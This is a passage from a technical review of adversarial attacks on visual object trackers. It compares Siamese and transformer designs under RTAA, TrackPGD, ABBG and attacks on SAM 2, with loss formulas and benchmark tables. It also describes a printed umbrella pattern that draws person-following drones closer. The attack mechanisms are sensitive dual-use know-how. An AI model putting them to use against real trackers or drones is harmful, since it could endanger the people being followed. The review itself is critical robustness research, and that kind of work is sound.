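On the VOT benchmarks the correlation is much higher: 1.0 on VOT2018 and 0.9 on the other two. This looks like strong support for a link between accuracy and fragility, but there is a duller explanation. Thanks to VOT's restarts, even a badly attacked tracker collects some overlap, and on VOT2018 all five end up between 0.076 and 0.104. If every tracker fell to 0.09, one that started at 0.415 would lose 78 per cent and one that started at 0.176 would lose 49 per cent. The relative drop then mostly repeats the clean ranking. (TransT is also only fourth of the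 five on clean VOT2018 video, so "more accurate" does not mean "transformer" there.)

### The same attack on TransT, with different results

The two outside studies conflict most seriously on TransT under RTAA. On OTB100, Jia and colleagues reduced TransT's AUC from 0.689 to 0.164, while Ye and colleagues reduced it from 0.690 to 0.018. The tracker, benchmark and attack are nominally the same, but the remaining scores differ by a factor of about nine.

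The same gap appears on VOT2018. Older editions of VOT measured robustness as a failure rate, which in the tables by Ye and colleagues works out to failures per 100 frames. Under RTAA, TransT scores 5.984, or one failure every 17 frames. Jia and colleagues report 1.709, which on the same scale is one every 59 frames. MixFormer, at 10.339, fails about every ten frames. Since the protocol skips five frames after each failure, MixFormer loses the target within about five frames of every restart.

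With the lower OTB100 score, TransT's relative drop would be 97.4 per cent, the largest among the five trackers instead of the smallest. The reproducibility study's near-total defeat of TransT on GOT-10k also fits the stronger version of the attack. The extra strength could come from a looser noise limit, different losses or different step counts, and the reproducibility study's pseudocode does allow more than 10 units of noise in total. Until someone runs one documented version on all the trackers, it remains unclear whether TransT or SiamRPN++ is more vulnerable to RTAA.

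### Random noise, transferred noise and a defence

Jia and colleagues also tested random noise of the same strength as the attack, a control that the reproducibility study lacked. On LaSOT, the noise lowered TransT's AUC from 0.654 to 0.560, nearly a fifth of the drop that RTAA caused. On OTB100 and UAV123, TransT lost a larger share of its score to noise than SiamRPN++, SiamCAR or DiMP did, which supports the suspicion that noise accounts for part of its losses in other studies. On VOT2018, though, noise lowered SiamRPN++'s EAO by 32 per cent and TransT's by only 15 per cent.

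In a transfer test, the group computed noise on SiamRPN++ and applied it to the other trackers.

| Tracker | Relative drop on OTB100 | Relative drop on UAV123 | Relative drop on LaSOT |
|---|---|---|---|
| SiamCAR | 53.4% | 63.4% | 44.2% |
| DiMP | 22.4% | 18.3% | 32.3% |
| TransT | 16.4% | 18.9% | 33.5% |
| RT-MDNet | 19.8% | 8.6% | 17.5% |

(The paper's table gives SiamCAR's attacked score on OTB100 as 0.325, but its text gives 0.352, which would make the drop 49.5 per cent.) The group attributes SiamCAR's large loss to its similar architecture. TransT loses far less, but attention may not be the reason, because DiMP, which has a learned classifier, loses about the same share as TransT.

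Another of their experiments makes the point more clearly. When the group computed noise on the ResNet version of SiamRPN++ and applied it to the AlexNet version, AUC fell by 18.0 per cent on OTB100 and 17.8 per cent on UAV123. Changing only the backbone of a Siamese tracker thus weakened the transfer about as much as switching to TransT did. (The LaSOT rows of that experiment are unusable. They largely repeat the UAV123 rows, and four of the six attacked scores are higher than the clean scores.)

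TransT's score drops less than SiamRPN++'s without a defence, but SiamRPN++ scores higher once the paper's defence is applied. The defence estimates the attacker's noise from the gradient of the same kind of loss and subtracts it from the image. On OTB100, SiamRPN++ recovers to an AUC of 0.413 and TransT to 0.384. On LaSOT, SiamRPN++ regains 81 per cent of its clean score and TransT 48 per cent, which puts SiamRPN++ ahead by about eight points. SiamRPN++ also leads on UAV123, VOT2018 and VOT2019. The researchers set the defence's parameters by hand for each tracker, so TransT may have had a poorer setting.

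### Event cameras and SAM 2

Two later studies attack only attention-based trackers. They can't compare the families, but they do test whether newer designs escape white-box attacks.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Attack for RGB-Event based Visual Object Tracking*, attacked CEUTrack, which uses a single Vision Transformer to combine ordinary video with data from an event camera. Event cameras record changes in brightness at each pixel. The attack's loss is based on the tracker's training loss, much as in RTAA. On the COESOT dataset, with the event data arranged as images, the attack lowered CEUTrack's success score from 61.4 to 0.7.

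The second sensor gave little protection. Noise in the ordinary frames alone lowered the score to 4.6, and noise in the event images alone lowered it to 14.6. When CEUTrack instead received the events as separate points in space and time, attacking those points alone barely changed the score (62.0 to 61.2). CEUTrack scores just 15.4 with those points as its only input, so it probably relies on them very little.

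On ordinary video alone, random noise lowered CEUTrack's score from 60.0 to 12.3, and the attack lowered it to 2.2. In the tests by Jia and colleagues, random noise of the attack's strength never lowered TransT's score by more than a fifth. Either CEUTrack is unusually sensitive to noise or the random noise used on it was much stronger. In both cases, the final score is weaker evidence for the effect of carefully chosen perturbations than it appears.

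Gebremedhin and colleagues attacked a newer type of tracker, SAM 2, which segments the target and uses attention to consult a memory of earlier frames. They tested the large version of SAM 2.1 and five trackers built on it, and measured tracking quality on a scale from 0 to 1. Adding one noise pattern to every frame of a video, with pixel values changed by at most 8 out of 255, lowered SAM 2's quality from 0.836 to 0.420. FAN, a 2020 attack developed for Siamese trackers, lowered it only to 0.701 in the same setting, so a tracker that loses little quality under an older attack can still be much more vulnerable to a different one.

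Altering only the first frame, with half as much noise per pixel, did far more damage than adding noise throughout the video and reduced SAM 2's quality to 0.076. In CSA's tests on SiamRPN++, by contrast, noise in the template did less damage than noise in the search region. The attacks are too different to compare directly, but SAM 2's memory offers a possible explanation, since an error in the first frame stays available to the tracker for the rest of the video. After an attack on the first frame, SAM 2 mostly reported the target as absent, and these errors rose from 0.4 to 65.7 per cent. Noise throughout the video more often made it follow the wrong object.

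Several of the five derived trackers have extra components for handling distractors or choosing memories. DAM4SAM and SAM2Long resisted noise throughout the video slightly better than the others, and SAMURAI did worst. Model size made little difference, as quality after the attack stayed between 0.387 and 0.420 across the four sizes of SAM 2.1. When noise computed on one variant was applied unchanged to another, quality was 0.447 to 0.642, or 0.076 to 0.192 if the noise altered only the first frame. The attacks transferred much better between these variants than between SiamRPN++ and TransT, but the variants are all built on the same SAM 2.1 model.

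### A physical test on person-following drones

A drone that follows a person uses the size of the tracker's bounding box to judge its distance from them. In *FlyTrap*, Xie, Fakih and colleagues (2025) tested whether a printed pattern on an umbrella could shrink that box and so draw the drone closer. They ran white-box attacks on the transformer tracker MixFormer and three versions of the Siamese tracker SiamRPN.

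The group counted a frame of recorded video as a success if the predicted box was small enough, lay within the umbrella and had high enough confidence. They averaged the success rate over a range of thresholds for size and confidence. The first column below covers the people and places used to make the patterns, and the other three cover new ones.

| Tracker | Known person and place | New place | New person | Both new |
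|---|---|---|---|---|
| MixFormer | 78.7% | 85.9% | 40.4% | 34.1% |
| SiamRPN, AlexNet | 35.6% | 50.2% | 67.9% | 33.0% |
| SiamRPN, ResNet | 50.8% | 55.2% | 63.5% | 42.8% |
| SiamRPN, MobileNet | 49.1% | 55.9% | 54.5% | 26.0% |

MixFormer is the easiest to fool when the attacker's pattern was made for the person being tracked, and the hardest when only the person is new. When both the person and the place are new, it falls in the middle. Its one-stream design may contribute to this. The template shapes the search features, so a pattern made with one person's template may fit that person too closely. The study did not test this explanation, and each column of results covers only six or seven videos.

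An umbrella showing a photograph of the target, with no adversarial pattern, succeeded in 46.3 per cent of cases against MixFormer and in 24.9 to 37.2 per cent against the SiamRPN versions. Part of MixFormer's weakness in the first column may therefore come from confusing a picture of the person with the person.

These percentages aren't comparable to drops in AO or AUC. An attack that makes the tracker lose its target completely would score very well on GOT-10k but fail here, because the drone has to keep following. The confidence threshold also affects trackers differently, since a score of 0.8 from MixFormer may not mean the same as 0.8 from SiamRPN.

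Patterns made for one tracker worked poorly on another, and even the version that transferred best had an average success rate of only 13.1 per cent. Xie and colleagues nevertheless report that the attack drew in three commercial drones, which they treated as black boxes. Those flights show that the threat extends beyond recorded video, but they don't allow a comparison of correlation-based trackers with attention-based ones.

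## TrackPGD, an attack on predicted masks

RTAA and SPARK need a list of scored candidates, which MixFormer and OSTrack do not output. But the versions of these trackers built for the VOT challenge output a mask. Before thresholding, a mask is a grid of probabilities, one per pixel, so an attacker can compute gradients from it. TrackPGD, which Nokabadi and colleagues posted in July 2024 and presented at a NeurIPS workshop later that year, computes its loss from this grid. It can attack any tracker that predicts masks, transformer or not.

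### From a mask to a loss

In every frame, the attack runs the tracker, computes a loss between the predicted mask $M$ and a reference mask $G$, and uses the gradient of the loss to change the pixels. The attacker has no true mask after the first frame, so $G$ is the mask that the tracker predicted for the previous frame. The attack starts from the clean image in each frame and clips the perturbed image to within $\epsilon$ of it after every step. This limits the total noise, which the printed pseudocode for RTAA does not do.

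The pseudocode does not specify whether $G$ comes from the clean or the attacked video. Using the attacked video could weaken the attack once it succeeds. If the previous mask were fully inverted, with the target marked as background, then pushing the new mask away from it would move the new mask towards the correct answer.

The loss builds on one from image segmentation. Gu, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *SegPGD*, started from the fact that an attack on a segmentation network has to fool thousands of pixels at once. Ordinary cross-entropy wastes effort here, because its gradient is largest for pixels that are already wrong. SegPGD therefore splits the loss in two:

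$$L_{\text{SegPGD}}(M,G)=\frac{1-\lambda}{HW}\sum_{j\in\text{correct}}L_j+\frac{\lambda}{HW}\sum_{k\in\text{wrong}}L_k,\qquad \lambda=\frac{t-1}{2T}.$$

Here $L_j$ is the cross-entropy of pixel $j$, $H$ and $W$ are the height and width of the image, and $t$ is the current step out of $T$. In the first step $\lambda$ is 0, so only correct pixels count. By the last step, correct and incorrect pixels have nearly equal weight. Gu and colleagues found that keeping $\lambda$ at 0 throughout works badly, since pixels left out of the loss can become correct again.

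A tracker's mask has only two classes, so making a pixel wrong means giving it the other label. TrackPGD uses this in its difference loss:

$$L_\Delta=L_{\text{SegPGD}}(M,G)-L_{\text{SegPGD}}(M,1-G).$$

The first term grows as the mask moves away from $G$, and the second shrinks as the mask approaches the inverted one, $1-G$. Let $p$ be the probability that the tracker gives to a pixel's label in $G$. The table shows how hard each loss pulls three example pixels towards the wrong label. The pull is measured by the gradient with respect to the pixel's raw score (before the sigmoid turns it into a probability), leaving out the factor $1/HW$. For cross-entropy, the pull is $1-p$. The attack takes ten steps.

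| Pixel | Label in $G$ | $p$ | Cross-entropy | SegPGD, step 1 | Difference loss, step 1 | SegPGD, step 10 | Difference loss, step 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | object | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.46 |
| B | background | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.47 |
| C | background | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.00 | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.48 |

Cross-entropy has its largest gradient on pixel C, which is already misclassified. SegPGD gives C no weight at first, but its gradient on A stays small because the tracker is confident about A. By the tenth step, the difference loss has almost equal gradients on all three pixels, and its gradient on A is about eight times as large as SegPGD's. Most pixels in a good mask resemble A, which probably explains why the difference loss makes the attack stronger.

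The target usually covers a small part of the image, so background pixels would dominate a plain average. Nokabadi and colleagues therefore put $L_\Delta$ into a focal loss, which was designed for training on unbalanced classes, and add a dice term:

$$L=\lambda_1\,\alpha_t(1-p)^{\gamma}L_\Delta+\lambda_2\big(1-2\,\text{IoU}(M,G)\big).$$

The factor $\alpha_t$ can give object pixels more weight than background pixels. The dice term depends on overlap, so correctly predicted background pixels do not affect it. If $G$ has four object pixels and the prediction covers three of them plus one background pixel, the IoU is 3/5 and the term is −0.2. If the prediction instead covers one object pixel and three background pixels, the IoU is 1/7 and the term rises to 0.71.

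The factor $(1-p)^\gamma$ is harder to justify. In training, it gives more weight to pixels that the network gets wrong, but in an attack, those are the pixels where the attack has already succeeded. With $\gamma=2$, a common choice, pixel C gets 49 times the weight of pixel A, which undoes much of what SegPGD was meant to achieve.

It may even reverse the direction of the attack. At step 10, pixel A contributes −0.98 to $L_\Delta$ (again without $1/HW$), and multiplying by its weight of 0.01 gives −0.0098. If the attack lowers $p$ to 0.80, the product becomes −0.60 × 0.04 = −0.024. The loss falls although the mask gets worse, so a step that raises the loss would make the tracker more certain of A. This assumes that the program applies the formula pixel by pixel and lets the gradient pass through the weight. Such a reversal would help explain why Nokabadi and colleagues choose the sign of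 the step separately for each tracker, according to which works best.

### Ablations on DAVIS2016

DAVIS2016 has 50 videos with annotated masks. The score is the mean overlap between predicted and true masks, as a percentage. On MixFormerM, the researchers kept the focal weighting and changed only the loss inside it.

| Loss inside the focal term | Mask overlap |
|---|---|
| No attack | 85.82 |
| SegPGD, away from $G$ | 52.86 |
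| SegPGD, towards $1-G$ | 37.28 |
| Difference loss | 30.30 |

Pushing the predicted mask towards the inverted mask lowers the overlap much more than pushing it away from the original, and combining the two lowers it by another 7 points. This fits the three-pixel example, where the pull on confident pixels comes mostly from the second term.

A second ablation switched off either the focal or the dice term and varied the coefficient of the other. The score averages mask overlap with the accuracy of the mask's outline. With the focal term alone, MixFormerM scored 27.73 to 27.97 as $\lambda_1$ went from 0.1 to 10,000. The coefficient should make no difference, because the attack uses only the sign of the gradient, which doesn't change when a single loss is multiplied by a positive number. The spread is therefore a rough measure of the noise in these experiments. With the dice term alone, the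 scores were about 30 for MixFormerM and 33 to 34 for TransT-SEG, so the focal term makes the stronger attack. Nokabadi and colleagues also note that MixFormerM suffers more than TransT-SEG, but under the focal term the gap is only about one point, and the comparison leaves out TransT-SEG's clean score.

When both terms are active, their ratio matters. The group tuned $(\lambda_1,\lambda_2)$ on the same dataset to (10, 2.5) for MixFormerM, (1, 10) for OSTrackSTS and (50, 2.5) for TransT-SEG. The paper gives no numerical noise limit, so its results do not show how much damage TrackPGD does at a given noise level.

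### Two very different results on VOT2022

| Tracker | Attack | EAO | VOT accuracy | VOT robustness | AUC without restarts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MixFormerM | none | 0.59 | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.72 |
| | TrackPGD | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| | relative drop | 96.94% | 75.44% | 91.14% | 91.70% |
| OSTrackSTS | none | 0.59 | 0.77 | 0.87 | 0.66 |
| | TrackPGD | 0.23 | 0.31 | 0.86 | 0.27 |
| | relative drop | 60.34% | 59.74% | 0.80% | 59.06% |

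TrackPGD lowers EAO more than CSA or the IoU attack does on both trackers. On MixFormerM, it removes almost all of the EAO score. On OSTrackSTS, it severely degrades the masks but hardly changes VOT robustness, which the IoU attack reduced to 0.60.

That can happen because Kristan, Leonardis and colleagues, in *The Tenth Visual Object Tracking VOT2022 Challenge Results*, count a failure only when the overlap drops below 0.1 and does not rise above it again within ten frames. OSTrackSTS's masks average an overlap of 0.31 under attack, which is poor but well above that limit.

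The rule can also count an empty mask as a failure but not an oversized one. Both trackers get their masks from AlphaRefine, which looks at a crop twice as wide and twice as high as the predicted box. If an attack made AlphaRefine mark the whole crop as target, an object that filled half of its box would still have an overlap of 0.125 with the mask, and the tracker would not fail. An empty mask has zero overlap and counts as a failure if it persists. The gap in VOT robustness could therefore come from the kind of error that each set of tuned weights produces.

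### AlphaRefine, the network under attack

Nokabadi and colleagues state that TrackPGD perturbs the segmentation network's search region in MixFormerM and OSTrackSTS, and that the tracking network's search region "remains untouched". The attention layers that make these trackers one-stream transformers therefore receive an unperturbed search region.

The network that receives the noise is built like a Siamese tracker. Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Alpha-Refine*, who include the team behind CSA, designed it as an add-on that sharpens another tracker's box. One branch takes a crop around the target from the first frame, and the other takes a crop around the base tracker's current box. Both use the same ResNet-34 backbone, and the network compares them by pixel-wise correlation:

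$$C_j=K_j * S,\qquad j=1,\dots,H_0W_0.$$

Here $S$ is the search feature grid and $K_j$ is the feature vector in one cell of the template's $H_0\times W_0$ grid. SiamFC slides the whole template over the search region and gets a single map, whereas AlphaRefine gets a separate map for each template cell, which preserves more of the object's shape. One head predicts the box's corners from these maps. Another, modelled on the segmentation network U-Net, enlarges them step by step into a mask. AlphaRefine cannot track by itself because the crop is small.

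Alpha-Refine may not be entirely free of attention. An earlier version of the paper, *Alpha-Refine* (2020), lists a variant marked "woNL", probably short for "without non-local", and non-local layers are closely related to self-attention. The final version uses correlation for its fusion step. The TrackPGD paper does not specify which version the two trackers used.

The most striking number in the TrackPGD paper, MixFormerM's 96.94 per cent, therefore measures damage to a correlation-based segmentation network attached to a transformer. MixFormer may not have lost the target, because a run of nearly empty masks counts as a failure even if the tracking network's own box stays in the right place. The paper reports no boxes for MixFormerM or OSTrackSTS under TrackPGD. OSTrackSTS's VOT robustness barely changed, as would be expected if its tracking network kept working normally. The two trackers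 could also differ in whether AlphaRefine's output influences the next search region, in which case a bad mask could make one of them lose the target but not the other.

The ablations on MixFormerM also provide no evidence about attention-based fusion. They show how to break AlphaRefine's masks, which matters to anyone who uses those masks.

The threat model is also somewhat artificial. Both networks crop their inputs from the same video frame, so an attacker who altered the frame would normally change both crops. Adding noise to only one crop requires access to the software between the two networks.

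Nokabadi and colleagues tested no Siamese tracker. A useful control would be to attach AlphaRefine to one and attack it in the same way. Yan and colleagues built such a tracker from SiamRPN++ in 2020, and AlphaRefine raised its AO on GOT-10k from 51.8 to 61.5. If TrackPGD damaged that tracker as much as it damaged MixFormerM, the transformer would not be the cause.

### TransT-SEG and RTS

TransT-SEG is a better test because a single network predicts both the box and the mask from features fused by attention. The gradient of the mask loss therefore passes through the attention layers, and the noise also affects the predicted box. The group compared TransT-SEG with RTS, a non-transformer discriminative tracker from 2022 that also predicts masks.

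| Tracker | Attack | GOT-10k AO | Relative drop | UAV123 AUC | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TransT-SEG | none | 0.719 | | 0.670 | |
| | TrackPGD | 0.139 | 80.7% | 0.135 | 79.9% |
| | RTAA | 0.127 | 82.3% | 0.058 | 91.3% |
| | SPARK | 0.120 | 83.3% | 0.050 | 92.5% |
| RTS | none | 0.736 | | 0.666 | |
| | TrackPGD | 0.292 | 60.3% | 0.427 | 35.9% |

On GOT-10k, TrackPGD degrades TransT-SEG's bounding boxes nearly as much as the two attacks designed for boxes. The paper also calls it closely competitive on UAV123, but that description is too favorable, because TransT-SEG's AUC under TrackPGD is more than twice its AUC under either of the other attacks.

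The first version of the paper reported how often TransT-SEG lost the target on VOT2016, where a tracker restarts after each failure. The tracker averaged 37 failures without an attack, 283 under SPARK, 483 under TrackPGD and 833 under RTAA. The order was the same on VOT2018. An attack that breaks tracking sooner should cause more failures under this protocol, so these counts make it less likely that SPARK did better than RTAA on VOT2022 for that reason.

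RTS holds up much better than TransT-SEG, and clean accuracy can't explain the difference because their clean scores are less than two points apart on both benchmarks. This makes them the best-matched transformer and non-transformer pair in the group's white-box tests. Taken at face value, the result suggests that the learned classifier is more robust than attention.

TrackPGD probably suits TransT-SEG better than RTS. Nokabadi and colleagues modelled its loss on the one used to train TransT-SEG. They tuned the weights for RTS too, choosing (1, 5), but kept the same form of loss. RTS also has a separate branch that locates the target, which TrackPGD's loss does not address directly. In TransT-SEG, noise aimed at the mask also disturbs the features that the box depends on. Combining the mask loss with one on RTS's localisation branch might close much of the gap in the attack's effect on the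 two trackers. This is plausible because DiMP, another discriminative tracker, collapsed when Jia and colleagues adapted RTAA to it.

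## ABBG, an attack on a single predicted box

TrackPGD works only on trackers that output a mask, and on MixFormerM and OSTrackSTS its noise never reached the tracking network. ABBG (Adversarial Bounding Boxes Generation) attacks the tracking network directly and needs only the one box it outputs. Nourilenjan Nokabadi and colleagues presented it at a NeurIPS workshop in 2024.

### From one box to a loss

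In every frame, ABBG makes 1,024 shifted and rescaled copies of the tracker's predicted box. It keeps some of them based on their overlap with the prediction and computes a smoothed L1 loss between them and the tracker's output. It then uses the gradient of this loss to alter the image's pixels, and repeats the step ten times. RTAA gives each of many predicted boxes a false label, whereas ABBG compares a single prediction with many false boxes. Each copy is only four numbers, so the copies add almost no computation to running the network.

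In its usual form, the smoothed L1 loss for a difference $d$ is

$$\ell(d)=\begin{cases}\tfrac{1}{2}d^2 & \text{if } |d|<1,\\ |d|-\tfrac{1}{2} & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

added up over the four values that describe a box. Suppose the tracker predicts a box centred at (128, 128), 60 pixels wide and 40 high. One copy moves it 10 pixels to the right and 6 down and enlarges it by a fifth, to 72 × 48. The four differences are 10, 6, 12 and 8, so the loss for this copy is 9.5 + 5.5 + 11.5 + 7.5 = 34. The two boxes share 2,128 square pixels and together cover 3,728, an overlap of 0.57.

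The paper's description of the overlap threshold is unclear, so it is hard to tell which copies the attack keeps. With a threshold of 0.5, the attack would keep the copy above if it is meant to use boxes close to the target, and discard it if it is meant to use boxes far away. How much the choice of copies matters depends on the coordinate units. In pixels, nearly every difference is larger than 1, where the loss is linear, so a distant copy produces no larger a gradient than a near one. If the coordinates run from 0 to 1 across a 256-pixel crop, all four differences fall in the curved part of the loss, the loss for the same copy is only 0.0026, and distant copies produce larger gradients.

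Whether the step raises or lowers the loss matters more. In an example using only the horizontal centre, the prediction is at 128 and three copies are at 120, 138 and 142. Raising the loss moves the prediction away from the majority, to the left. Once it has passed 120, all three copies lie to its right, so raising the loss keeps moving it left. Lowering the loss would move the prediction to 138, the middle copy, and leave it there. The attack therefore has to raise the loss if the copies surround the original prediction. The initial direction then depends on a small imbalance in the random sample, but this does not hinder the attack because an error in any direction is enough.

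### How a box leads back to the pixels

MixFormer's head suits such an attack well. Cui and colleagues compute each corner of the box as the mean position under a probability map. If a softmax produces the probabilities $p_i$ from raw scores $s_i$, a corner's horizontal position $x$ and its gradient are

$$x=\sum_i p_i x_i,\qquad \frac{\partial x}{\partial s_i}=p_i\,(x_i-x),$$

where $x_i$ is the horizontal position of cell $i$. Every cell with some probability and some distance from the corner gives the attacker a handle. Let the corner be at 100 and let a cell at 150 have a probability of 0.01. Raising that cell's raw score by 5 lifts its probability to 0.60 and moves the corner by about 30 pixels. The attack does not have to defeat the strongest response outright, because the corner moves with every shift in probability.

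*Robust Object Modeling for Visual Tracking* (Cai, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes a ROMTrack head that produces three maps: a target score, a small position offset and a box size for every patch of the search region. A 256 × 256 crop with patches of 16 × 16 pixels has 256 positions, so ROMTrack computes 256 scored boxes and then keeps one. The reproducibility study marked RTAA and SPARK as "not applicable" to ROMTrack because the full set of boxes does not appear in its output. But a white-box attacker can read the maps inside the network. Cai and colleagues also train the head with the losses RTAA needs, a classification loss and two box losses, so the obstacle was in the published attack code rather than in the tracker.

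ABBG uses only the final predicted box. Selecting the highest-scoring position provides no useful gradient, so a loss on the box acts directly only on the offset and size predicted at that position. The offset ranges from 0 to 1, so if it is measured in patches, it can move the centre by at most 16 pixels, but the size can shrink to almost nothing or grow to fill the crop. A box with the right centre but a quarter of the target's width and height has an overlap of 1/16 (about 0.06), and the next search region will be a quarter as wide. ABBG may therefore defeat ROMTrack mainly by distorting the size of its box, although the noise could also move the peak of the score map as a side effect.

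### Results on GOT-10k

| Tracker | How it compares | Clean AO | AO under ABBG | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MixFormer | attention, one stream | 0.696 | 0.002 | 99.7% |
| ROMTrack | attention, one stream | 0.729 | 0.006 | 99.2% |
| TransT-M | attention, two streams | 0.734 | 0.027 | 96.3% |

These scores are close to the minimum of zero. On a 100-frame video, MixFormer's AO of 0.002 amounts to a total overlap of 0.2, so on average it can't have tracked the target at an overlap of 0.8 for even one frame after the attack began. The noise from the first attacked frame or two must already be enough to make the tracker lose the target, and the loop of prediction and cropping then keeps it from recovering. TransT-M's 0.027 would correspond to about three good frames in 100.

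The three trackers rank in the reverse of their order under the IoU attack, in which MixFormer lost 10.2 per cent, ROMTrack 18.1 and TransT-M 20.0. The new order means little because all three are so close to zero, but MixFormer's good result under the IoU attack was a poor guide to its behaviour under a white-box attack.

### TransT-M under four white-box attacks

The paper compares SPARK, RTAA, TrackPGD and ABBG on TransT-M, because all four can run on a tracker that outputs both candidates and a mask. Nourilenjan Nokabadi and colleagues claim in their abstract that ABBG outperforms existing attacks on GOT-10k, UAV123 and the mask version of VOT2022.

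TrackPGD is the weak rival in this comparison. It leaves TransT-M with an AO of 0.388 on GOT-10k, a relative drop of 47 per cent, and an AUC of 0.264 on UAV123. (Two of the paper's percentage drops for success on UAV123 do not match the scores beside them, so the scores are the safer guide.) In the TrackPGD paper, Nokabadi and colleagues reported far lower scores, 0.139 and 0.135, for the closely related TransT-SEG under the same attack. Either TransT-M is more robust than TransT-SEG or TrackPGD was not at full strength. The latter is plausible because TrackPGD has two loss weights that its designers tuned separately for each tracker, and the best values differed widely. ABBG's lead may therefore be partly due to the wrong settings for TrackPGD.

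For MixFormer and ROMTrack, the claim to outperform existing attacks has a different meaning because, without masks, the only earlier attacks that the group had run on these two trackers were the IoU attack and CSA, neither of which uses the tracker's gradients. A white-box attack like ABBG would be expected to do more damage than either, so the important result is the size of the difference.

### What the earlier robustness consisted of

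The same problem arose earlier in research on defending image classifiers, where many defences stopped existing attacks but failed against the next attack designed with them in mind. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) therefore calls for testing every proposed defence against an adaptive attack, one built after the defence is fully specified, by an attacker who knows how it works and is limited only by the threat model. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues circumvented thirteen published defences whose evaluations had already attempted adaptive attacks. No single strategy would have worked on all thirteen, and they conclude that such attacks can't be automated.

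MixFormer's single box was an unintended defence. It kept RTAA and SPARK from running, so the tracker looked good in tables that contained only weaker attacks. Nourilenjan Nokabadi and colleagues partly recognised this in the reproducibility study, where they wrote that MixFormer and ROMTrack "were not being challenged enough" and called for new white-box attacks, which they later supplied themselves. Yet they also concluded in the study's abstract that transformer trackers with stronger cross-attention achieve greater adversarial robustness. The ABBG results largely undermine that conclusion as a general claim, because the two trackers that mix template and search region most deeply ended up with the lowest scores of the three in the table.

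The mismatch in the loss explains why the reproducibility study had no white-box results for these two trackers, but it is not the only reason the earlier attacks failed. The IoU attack needs only one box per frame, which MixFormer outputs, yet MixFormer still kept an AO of 0.625 under that attack. Unlike ABBG, the IoU attack had no access to the gradient. ABBG also uses a different loss and limits the noise differently, so the gap between 0.625 and 0.002 is not the effect of a better loss alone. For an attacker who can see only the boxes, the IoU attack's results remain the relevant ones, though a better black-box attack may turn up.

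*When Efficiency Becomes Fragility* (2026), a more recent paper, illustrates the need for a suitable loss within a single threat model. It attacks drone trackers that choose which parts of the network to run for each frame. In its ablation, removing the component aimed at this choice made the largest difference of any removal.

The 2018 paper also proposes a stricter way of reporting several attacks. Let $f(a(x))$ be the score that remains when attack $a$ runs on input $x$. Most tables average over the inputs first, so that the strongest attack is the one with the lowest average:

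$$\min_{a}\ \operatorname*{mean}_{x}\ f(a(x)).$$

The paper recommends choosing the best attack for each input and averaging afterwards:

$$\operatorname*{mean}_{x}\ \min_{a}\ f(a(x)).$$

The GOT-10k results for SiamRPN, TransT and the others list each attack's average separately, so they may overstate the overlap a tracker would keep against an attacker who can choose the most damaging attack for each video. Suppose attack A leaves a tracker with an overlap of 0.1 on one video and 0.7 on another, and attack B leaves it with 0.6 and 0.2. Each attack averages 0.4, but choosing the more damaging one for each video brings the average down to 0.15. Choosing this way can never give a higher average than using a single attack throughout. This hardly matters for ABBG, whose average of 0.002 leaves almost no room for a worse result.

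In all of these experiments, a single successful attack within a budget that everyone accepts proves that a tracker is vulnerable, whereas no number of failed attacks can show that it is robust.

### The noise limit and the missing trackers

The ABBG result is weakest on whether the attack stays within a generally accepted budget. Its limit of ten units applies to each update rather than to the total, as in the printed pseudocode for RTAA. A version that held the total to 10 would probably still do severe damage, since properly limited white-box attacks did so to SiamRPN++ and DiMP, but it might not reduce MixFormer's score to 0.002.

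The ABBG paper has also had less scrutiny than the reproducibility study, which went through open peer review. ABBG appeared as a workshop poster. The publication list at Mila, its first author's research institute in Montreal, shows a later conference publication for TrackPGD, in May 2025, but none for ABBG. There appears to be no independent replication, and the newer white-box attacks are no substitute for one because they target other kinds of tracker. Chen and colleagues attacked a tracker that also uses an event camera, and Gebremedhin and colleagues attacked SAM 2. *Safety in Embodied AI*, a survey from May 2026, gives RTAA and TrackPGD, but not ABBG, as its examples of white-box attacks on single-object trackers.

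The ABBG experiments do not include OSTrack, although the attack should run on it with little change because its head produces the same three maps as ROMTrack's and also outputs a single box. The group's only white-box result for OSTrack is still TrackPGD's, which concerns the segmentation network attached to the tracker.

The paper doesn't test a Siamese tracker either, which is the more serious omission for a comparison of the two families. The attack could be applied to one. SiamRPN++ also outputs a single box per frame, and the box's position and size come from the winning candidate's regression outputs, so gradients can flow back to the pixels. ABBG could therefore have been the first white-box attack in these studies to treat correlation and attention trackers identically, regardless of which candidates or labels each provides. Its results show that three attention-based trackers fail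 almost completely, but RTAA had already brought SiamRPN and DaSiamRPN to within four points of zero.

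## Whether attention-based fusion adds or removes robustness

In the abstract of their 2024 reproducibility study, Nourilenjan Nokabadi and colleagues claim that newer transformer trackers "having a stronger cross-attention modeling achieve a greater adversarial robustness". The ABBG results count against this for white-box attacks. The claim might still hold for weaker attacks, which can be tested using the study's own results.

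The study describes TransT's fusion as light, MixFormer's as deeper and ROMTrack's as the heaviest, because of its variation tokens. If heavier fusion protected a tracker, the relative drop in AO should shrink in that order. Under the IoU attack, the drop is 26.4 per cent for TransT, 10.2 for MixFormer and 18.1 for ROMTrack. Under CSA, the drops are 6.1, 8.3 and 1.8 per cent. ROMTrack's drop is smaller than TransT's under both attacks, as it should be if heavier fusion helps, but MixFormer's should fall between them and is instead the smallest under the IoU attack and the largest under CSA. Even a perfect match under one attack would have been weak evidence, because three trackers can be ordered in only six ways, so the predicted order would appear by chance one time in six.

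The study also never defines "stronger" cross-attention. TransT passes information between the template and search region in both directions, but only in four layers and a final step. MixFormer passes it in 21 blocks, but only from the template to the search region. Which fusion is stronger therefore depends on whether one counts layers or directions. The trackers also differ in backbone, pre-training and head, and no published experiment appears to vary fusion alone and then attack the resulting trackers. The remaining evidence is indirect and comes from the equations, which show where noise can travel, and from better-controlled experiments on image classifiers and object detectors.

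### What attention does with a wrong score

For example, a tracker might compare one template patch with three patches of the search region and score the target 4, a distractor 2 and the background 0. An attack on the search region might then change the scores to 3, 3.5 and 0.

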